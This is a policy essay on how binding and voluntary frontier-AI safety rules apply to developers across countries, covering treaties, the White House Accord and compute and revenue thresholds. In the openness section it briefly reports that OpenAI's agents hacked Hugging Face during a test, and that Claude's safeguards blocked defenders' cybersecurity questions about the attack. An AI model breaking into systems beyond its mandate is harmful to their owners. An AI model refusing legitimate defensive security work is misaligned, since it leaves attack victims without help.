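Aviation is closer to what Trager and colleagues have in mind, because its regulators rate governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against ICAO's standards. If a country fails, its airlines can't open new routes to the United States. Mexico failed in May 2021 and didn't regain its rating until September 2023. Until then,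 even a well-run Mexican airline couldn't add US routes, because the government's oversight had fallen short.

That was hard on the airlines, but it gave them a strong reason to press for a better regulator. A similar rating could influence a country like Singapore, whose developers need foreign customers. Trager and colleagues also cite aviation's safety record, which improved from 41 accidents worldwide in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for a good share of that improvement, so the figures don't show how much the ratings contributed.

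The aviation system depends on a few large markets being able to exclude airlines based in smaller ones. In AI, the governments that most need to pass the test are those of the United States and China, and excluding their developers would hurt the countries that did it. Governments also broadly agree on aviation safety because no state gains from its own airliners crashing. With AI, a government may well think, at least until something goes wrong, that it gains from letting its developers move faster than a rival's.

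### From the Seoul commitments to the diplomacy of 2026

The widest agreement so far on frontier safety was a set of promises by companies. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 developers from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Zhipu from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Samsung from South Korea. Four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

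By March 2025, the American evaluation group METR had counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, although xAI's was still a draft. All twelve had signed the commitments, ten of them in Seoul and two later. None of the Chinese signatories was among them, so the same neutral text had produced different results. No government had promised to do anything about companies that missed the deadline. The companies that met it had each chosen their own limits, so even full compliance would not have created a common floor.

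On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on behalf of a group of political leaders. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. It also asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

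The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The countries included Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Kenya and Türkiye. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them, as The Jakarta Post noted in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

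So most of the governments that could send inspectors into a frontier lab did not sign. The list of signatories is still useful because it includes Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, the two countries Lintang's founders would be choosing between. It also includes the Netherlands, which could restrict exports of ASML's machines if the signatories ever wanted to attach trade penalties to a common floor. They haven't suggested doing so. Hindustan Times points out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and doesn't say where the thresholds would lie.

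Canada has a separate plan for a Technology Stability Board. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor the financial system and make recommendations. He compared Altman's forum to that body at the G7 lunch, and by September he was calling for a board of this kind himself. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. That goes well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which doesn't examine individual banks before they open. On 3 December, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), Solomon called the new board urgent but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it would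 definitely be created.

In July 2025, China's Premier Li Qiang made his country's own proposal, a World AI Cooperation Organization with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The government presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries. It would attract members by offering technology and a voice, with no penalty for staying out. That might appeal to governments that don't want to depend on American goodwill. But if a Shanghai organisation and an American forum each set standards, a developer could choose the easier set, and states outside both camps would have to decide whose certificate to trust. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests the two countries were moving further apart during the summer, even as all 193 UN members met in Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

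Unlike the other sponsors, the EU already has a binding law. Von der Leyen has said that Europe will work with Canada and other countries on evaluating models, early warnings and AI security. France stayed off the September list and produced its own text, President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it in November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth.

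Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he instead wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. He is right that existing law could do more, but it wouldn't reach a Chinese developer with no European or American business. Governments can also negotiate while enforcing their own laws, and a government that punishes its own companies for hacking would probably be more persuasive when it asked others to do the same.

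Governments can sometimes negotiate quickly. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments agreed the convention behind ICAO in about a month in 1944. But President Roosevelt had invited them to those talks. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Two days earlier, however, American and Chinese officials had pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A deal between those two governments alone would cover most frontier developers, and other countries could then decide whether to build on it.

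## The case against a mandatory floor that crosses borders

Opponents of any mandatory cross-border floor agree on little else. Some object to who would write it. Others worry that it would burden newcomers or weaken the American lead over China, and a few doubt that controlling models is the best way to protect people. Many would accept a voluntary safety standard.

### Sovereignty

Chinese objections are mostly about who writes the standards. After Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes this passage and reports that the official response dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook".

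A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to manage a competitor and is using safety as a pretext. Amodei's plan calls for companies in democracies to coordinate before anyone brings in China, and passing an American safety test would not exempt Zhipu from the November chip rule.

Xi Jinping made a counter-offer in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, backing open-source AI and stressing inclusiveness and the variety of the world's cultures. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* interprets that emphasis as meant for developing countries. One contributor had learned on a visit to Chinese labs that a Chinese company was helping Kazakhstan build its national AI programme.

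Governments like Kazakhstan's object that they would have to live under rules they didn't write. They may also have different priorities. The organisers of this summer's UN dialogue in Geneva collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. A health ministry with very few doctors might accept more risk from a model than EU regulators would, and a mandatory floor could take that choice away.

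China has weak grounds for objecting to market rules in principle, because its main AI rule is itself a market rule. Its guidance on loss of control and biological weapons also suggests that the two sides disagree more about who should write a floor than about what belongs in it, which is an argument for negotiating the floor with Beijing.

Smaller states would not gain any say by doing without a floor. A developer in California already decides what its model will refuse to do in Nairobi, and in June the US government cut off foreign users without consulting anyone. A floor limited to dangers that cross borders would leave Kenya free to decide how its clinics use AI, but Kenya would have a better reason to accept the floor if it had a vote on it.

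### Competition and the race with China

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply. It suggests that open models may be the real target, and notes that coordination with China would also restrain cheap rivals such as DeepSeek. It compares Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver with the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which American industries wrote their own codes of competition. It adds that companies that lose money on training would gain from a slowdown because they could spend less without fear of being overtaken.

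Vice President JD Vance has also warned that calls for regulation could be a "Trojan horse" for companies that would profit from the rules, according to the Vietnamese report *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng* (24h). Smaller developers have had grounds for suspicion too. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they were unhappy with the White House for working out its approach behind closed doors with the biggest companies.

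The objection about the cost to startups is easier to answer, because few of them would meet the revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's framework, and a company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for tests. The motives of the people involved don't settle much. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would slow down, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has as much reason to oppose a floor as Amodei may have to support one.

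The point about open models is harder to answer. A rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model favors closed companies, even though it applies to everyone. Anthropic can comply by switching off its servers, but a company that has published its weights can't comply. If closed companies draft the floor, they may include such requirements without noticing the effect on their rivals.

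The Trump administration worries most about losing to China. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump said in September that "whoever wins super intelligence wins," using his preferred term for AI, and that there would probably be no second place. On this view, American companies can't spare the months that mandatory tests would take, because whichever country leads will set the terms for everyone else, presumably including on safety.

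This is a good argument against a floor that binds only American companies, but it is much weaker if the floor also binds Chinese companies, because a test that delays both sides by a month does not change the gap between them. The administration could reply that Beijing would cheat. That is a serious worry, but better verification could reduce it.

The speed of AI development is also one argument for rules, because a company racing to release its next model has little time to investigate what went wrong with the last one. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

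### Openness

Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu and teaches at Tsinghua University, thinks that restricting access makes AI less secure. In a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, reproduced in full in Wallstreetcn's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), he wrote that real security comes from many people building, sharing and overseeing the technology in the open. He argued that frontier AI should not belong to a few people or be withdrawn at any time under a few rules. Washington had lifted its order against Fable 5 less than two weeks earlier.

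Zhipu acted on this belief by releasing GLM-5.2, its most capable open model at the time, under a licence that lets anyone download it and sell products built on it (Business Standard, *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*).

An incident that same month illustrates Tang's argument. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, the platform's staff wanted a model to help them decode the attack. According to The American Conservative, they couldn't use Claude because its safeguards restricted questions about cybersecurity, so they used GLM. If a floor had required every model to refuse such questions, the victims would have had no AI help.

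But attackers can download GLM too. Outsiders mostly begin examining an open model after its release, when nobody can withdraw the copies. Openness works well for ordinary software partly because users want the repaired version when somebody finds a flaw, whereas a criminal using a model to write malware would not want to update it.

Tang supports safety work, which his letter makes one of Zhipu's four research priorities and the one he most wanted to stress. He plans to spend heavily on interpretability, or working out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does, and he calls safety a precondition for allowing a technology this powerful at all. He might therefore accept a floor that required tests before publication without forbidding publication. But his letter also commits Zhipu to writing national law into its models' values and to serving China's national strategy, so he would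 probably want those tests to be Chinese.

### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

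Kapoor and Narayanan set out much of the reasoning in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. An email that persuades an employee to click on a link could be marketing or the start of a cyberattack. The employer's mail system can better tell which, because it can check where the link leads. They also argue that limiting powerful AI to a few developers is hard to enforce and makes everyone depend on those developers' security.

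Their approach is attractive to a country without a frontier developer. Germany can make its hospitals patch their software and keep backups wherever Lintang has its headquarters. The same defences work whether a model was sold by Lintang, stolen or downloaded by a hobbyist. A government can also screen orders for synthetic DNA at its own laboratories, although a buyer might then order from a country that doesn't screen them.

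But if organisations are slow to adopt AI, they will probably also be slow to adopt defences against it. To replace an old computer system, a hospital needs a budget, a supplier and a time when it can take the system offline, while an attacker needs none of these. Some dangers also heavily favour the attacker. A new virus could infect people around the world while laboratories were still developing a vaccine.

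Resilience also depends on information that developers have. A hospital can prepare better if it knows that a new model is unusually good at breaking into hospital systems, and the developer's tests may be the only way to find out before an attack. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give governments good reason not to rely on a floor alone, but mandatory tests and incident reports would help with the defences these researchers want.

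### The White House Accord

The United States has chosen a voluntary approach for now. During the summer the White House considered an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, like the body Hassabis proposed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Trump in mid-August that he opposed it, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic summary of Politico's reporting.

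Zuckerberg then came up with an alternative. He discussed it with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and sent a draft to other executives, as Stan (2026) recounts in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Gold (2026) broke the story in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

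The text is 308 words long and asks each company for four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
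3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from inside and outside and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge. Mondaq points out that it also doesn't define an independent auditor or require anyone to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord prescribes no single testing method. The auditor's independence matters because the company chooses and pays the auditor. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A firm with that much to lose may hesitate to report bad findings.

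The Accord is therefore closer to a shared procedure than to a safety floor. Two companies could follow all four layers and still accept very different risks. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their own controls by 31 January 2027. Whether they meet these deadlines should show fairly soon if they are serious, but each company will still write its own minimum standards.

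The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* finds little in the four commitments that leading developers hadn't already promised. It suggests a further promise to meet regularly and agree on standards could matter more. Companies that discuss slowing down together risk breaking competition law, and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of doing so. If the Accord gives them legal cover for such talks, they could agree on something more demanding.

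### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They first wanted federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), but now hope to launch the body without it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

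The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and spell out what the companies' existing promises require. Its planners haven't decided whether it should test models itself. These details come from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Accredited auditors and common reporting rules would fill two of the largest gaps in the Accord.

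The membership rules are still open. Meta and many developers of open models will probably not be in the first round of evaluations, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear this would create a new barrier to entry. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

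The comparison with FINRA also leaves out that federal law requires nearly every American broker that deals with the public to join FINRA. A broker that FINRA expels is therefore usually out of business, whereas a developer could leave the Standards Authority and carry on as before.

### Whether a voluntary standard depends less on headquarters

A voluntary standard avoids the jurisdiction problem. Lintang could hire an auditor from London and give it access to the Malaysian data centre without an order from any government. Chinese, Emirati and South Korean companies also joined the Seoul commitments voluntarily.

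Film ratings show how such a standard can gain some force. Al Bayan reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, proposed the Motion Picture Association as a model for AI. A French studio can submit a film for an American rating just as a Californian one can. Neither has to, but many American cinemas won't show an unrated film. For AI, cloud marketplaces, insurers and large customers could do the same by refusing models that no accredited auditor had checked. They would have little influence over a developer that sold only in its own country or gave its weights away.

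The current schemes are a long way from that:

| Scheme | Companies involved | Foreign developers | Those that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American signatories | None has signed | No stated consequence |
| Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as planners | Undecided | Undecided |
| Dumfries House Principles | Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch | No reported bar | No penalty; the principles are not meant to shape regulation |

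Even some American companies have stayed out of the Accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch but didn't sign, and neither did the executives from AMD and Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon were attracted to a text from outside the United States, the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented in London on 4 December, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The companies named at that launch were all American or American-owned, however. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members, has also proposed guidelines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), so a developer may soon be able to choose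 the easiest standard.

American law gives foreign companies a reason not to sign the Accord. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly likes the Accord, notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might punish a company that breaks its public promises. If Lintang signed, its sales in Illinois could expose it to such a case, which it could avoid by making no promise. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might eventually treat the Accord as the industry's standard of care, which would also affect companies that hadn't signed. But that would take lawsuits, and probably a serious accident first.

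Washington can also put pressure on American companies without a law. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this has in practice become a licensing system, in which the president decides what standards models must meet and when companies may release them. If that is right, the voluntary approach depends heavily on where a developer is headquartered, because a company in Hangzhou can ignore White House pressure that a company in San Francisco can hardly refuse.

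The leading companies could themselves try to bind outsiders, for example by persuading cloud providers to refuse any developer that hadn't joined the Standards Authority. That would look a lot like the cartel The American Conservative describes, and competition law might forbid it. Congress could authorise the refusal, but then the standard would no longer be voluntary. The Accord allows for legislation, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

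## Whether thresholds that name no country cover developers in every country

A law that turned the Accord into binding rules would have to define which companies it covered. Existing laws mostly do this with numerical thresholds, such as the computing power used to train a model or the developer's revenue. The wording of these thresholds is neutral because it mentions no country, but they may not cover developers in every country equally, since coverage depends on which developers exceed them.

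### Whom the existing laws cover

| Law | Models | Who has the heaviest duties | Link to the territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can designate others | Every provider of such a model | The provider places the model on the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Developers with revenue above $500 million | None stated |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | The same | Someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York |
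| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | The same | Similar words, but only for the disclosure statement |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶, plus further criteria | Businesses responsible for such systems | Acts abroad count if they affect the Korean market or users |

The three American states use almost the same definitions. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must report critical safety incidents and publish a few facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and the languages it supports. Only a "large frontier developer" must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

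The states differ more on territory. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, limits the whole law to models with a link to New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, mentions a link to Illinois only in its requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, California's law has no such clause. Read literally, it covers a company in Hangzhou that has never dealt with anyone in California. A court would almost certainly require some connection to the state, partly because the US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate commerce elsewhere.

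New York's wording may cover even developers with no customers in the state, such as Lintang. If a bank in Manhattan downloads Lintang's weights and runs them on its own machines, the model is arguably operating in New York. The bank would have no duties as a frontier developer, because the definition excludes companies that only use or host other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

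The New York law also exempts academic research at accredited universities in New York State, but not at universities in other countries. This local preference matters little for now because hardly any university can afford a training run of this size.

South Korea's law applies to "acts conducted abroad that affect the domestic market or users", as quoted in FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?* However, its safety duties cover few models. Chambers and Partners' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* explains that, under the draft decree, a system had to reach 10²⁶ operations and also meet criteria that the science minister would set in light of the state of the technology and the degree of risk. When the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad qualified, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets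 AI safety rules, first in world*, which would mean that the safety duties treated all developers equally but did not yet bind any of them.

Korea's duty to appoint a domestic representative has separate thresholds. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists three, any one of which can be enough: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. Asia Business Daily reports that total revenue is counted at the level of the company's headquarters, so Lintang's worldwide turnover of €2 billion would meet the first threshold. If Lintang served Korean customers, it would probably need a representative in Seoul even if its model was far too small for the safety duties to apply.

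*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, objects that these thresholds subject foreign firms to stricter oversight because of their size and location. It proposes basing oversight only on whether a system is "high-impact", the law's term for AI in sensitive areas such as health care. That would be fairer if the representative requirement added safety duties. But Korean companies already have an address where officials can find them, and asking a foreign company to provide one seems a modest burden.

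### Estimating training compute

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute if they know its size and how much data the developer used:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict the next token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count.

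Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

That is less than a third of the EU's threshold and about 3 percent of the American states'. The same calculation for some other models, using figures their developers have published, gives:

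| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion, including K2's | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu, February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |

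Meta's model used nearly 13 times as much compute as Kimi K2 and is well above the EU's threshold. Kimi K2 is below the threshold, although it is a year newer and much better at tasks such as programming. A threshold that names no country can therefore cover an older American model but not a stronger Chinese one.

American chip policy probably helps keep some developers below the thresholds in safety laws. A developer that can't buy enough chips has a strong reason to find methods that need less computing power, and the less it uses, the further it stays below the thresholds.

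The estimates leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. If Zhipu had used half as much compute on this stage as the estimate for GLM-5 already counts, the model would have passed 10²⁵. To pass 10²⁶, it would have needed more than 13 times the estimated compute for this stage alone.

Few training compute figures are public for Chinese models from later in 2026. Some of these models have probably crossed the EU's threshold, since a model with 100 billion active parameters would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The same model would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold, which seems much less likely given the shortage of chips.

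### Claude models below the American line

The state laws also don't cover many frontier models made in America. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these were among the most capable models of their time. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*). A commenter there noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

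Anthropic is a frontier developer if even one of its models is above the threshold. But the main duties apply to its frontier models, so New York requires neither a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold nor a report of a critical incident involving that model. Under the Illinois law, developers are expressly "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with smaller models.

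Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law. McCandlish expects the lower threshold in Anthropic's June framework, 10²⁵, to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

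That is some evidence that Anthropic isn't just trying to burden its rivals. But it wouldn't ensure equal coverage. On the pretraining estimates, a threshold of 10²⁵ would still miss Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. The threshold of 10²⁴ that Trager and colleagues used as an example would cover both, but also many older models that nobody now considers dangerous. Legislators would also have to keep lowering the threshold as training became more efficient.

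### Fine-tuning, borrowed models and distillation

A developer can't avoid the American thresholds by training in stages. New York and Illinois count the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes afterwards. If Lintang spent 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the first stage and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would make the resulting model a frontier model.

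Coverage is less clear when two companies develop the same model. If a company in Hangzhou publishes a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and Lintang spends another 2 × 10²⁵ improving it, the combined total exceeds the threshold. But New York's definition of a frontier developer requires the company itself to have used, or to intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Neither company has, so apparently neither is covered.

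Under an earlier version of the Illinois bill, a company that modified another developer's model would have been the frontier developer of the new version if it met the definition, and the original developer would not have been responsible for that version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed deleting these provisions, and the final law doesn't contain them. South Korea does treat some modifications as development, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

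The American laws have a larger gap for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can learn a lot this way without its developer repeating the work that went into the stronger one. According to JD Supra, the RAISE Act originally covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the final version dropped this rule. The EU's approach is somewhat broader because the AI Act's recitals also count computing used to generate synthetic training data.

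ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. Distillation is only one way they do this, and some American start-ups use it too. Still, dropping the rule probably helps Chinese developers more than it helps OpenAI or Anthropic, even if nobody in New York intended that.

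### Which developers fall below the revenue line

California first planned a $100 million threshold for large developers. The legislature raised it to $500 million to address opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature also removed a provision that would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. A state department now recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them.

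The test counts gross revenue from the previous calendar year, whether or not the money came from AI or from the United States. It includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or are under common control with it. Lintang would therefore count as large even if it earned almost nothing itself, as long as its parent in Beijing earned enough.

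Counting affiliates' revenue means that the rule covers the AI divisions of big companies in every country. Revenue from Alibaba's online shops would make it a large developer if it trained a model above the compute threshold, just as advertising revenue does for Google. DeepSeek's founder also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue should count towards DeepSeek's. Two companies controlled by the same government might also be affiliates of each other. If so, a small laboratory owned by the Chinese state would qualify as a large developer because of a state oil company's revenue, while a similar private laboratory would not.

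Independent developers are more likely to fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. When Zhipu applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it reported revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) for 2024. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported about $31 million. Both have grown since, and New York's law, which takes effect in January, will use 2026 revenue. But a developer that gives its weights away or charges very little can have an excellent model long before its revenue reaches the threshold.

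An American start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing also falls below the revenue threshold. The test therefore exempts companies with little revenue, whatever their country. In practice it probably exempts more of the leading Chinese developers than of the American ones, because American companies charge more and have richer customers at home.

Companies below the revenue threshold have only light duties. For example, if Zhipu offered Illinois customers a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have to publish the languages the model supports but not whether the model helps with nerve agents. The New York and Illinois civil penalties for failing to publish a required document or report an incident also apply only to large developers.

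### Capability benchmarks

A law meant to regulate capable models could base its threshold on capability itself. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* combines results from many tests into a single score, and a legislature could set a threshold on a similar scale. A more efficient developer would then no longer fall below the threshold just because it used less computing power.

The choice of measure affects which models a threshold covers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan objects that those stages can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI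 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should make it the better model, but it scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no good scale for AI capability, because one extra point doesn't always represent the same improvement and every test measures something slightly different from capability itself. The uneven scale is not a serious problem for a threshold, which only has to separate models above it from those below, but the mismatch between tests and capability is. A model could score poorly on general knowledge and still be extremely good at breaking into computers, so a safety floor would do better to use tests of the particular dangers it is meant to prevent.

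Whether a threshold favours any country depends partly on whether it rises as the best models improve. If a law covered only models close to the best in the world, it would usually cover American developers but might miss Chinese developers six months behind, even when their models had reached a level considered dangerous half a year earlier. A fixed threshold for dangerous ability would cover both, though at different times. The tests should also work equally well in different languages. Otherwise, a model that is better in Chinese than in English could look harmless when tested in English.

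### Designation by a regulator

The EU combines a compute threshold with a power to make exceptions. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Commission could therefore cover Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5 without lowering the threshold for everyone. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't present systemic risks.

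This law comes closer to equal coverage than any other existing law. It has the lowest compute threshold, its safety duties apply regardless of revenue, and it doesn't depend entirely on a number that developers are learning to stay below.

Officials could choose which models to designate for political reasons. The Commission might designate a Chinese model but not a similar one from the French developer Mistral, or avoid designating an American model during trade talks. Published criteria make this harder, and a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider or challenge the decision in court. But a court can more easily correct an unfair designation than a failure to designate, because a developer that escapes designation has no reason to complain.

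One of the EU's criteria may also favour models that people download. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A company that sells access online knows how many customers it has, but one that publishes weights may have no registered users, however many European businesses run its model.

### Rules for large companies

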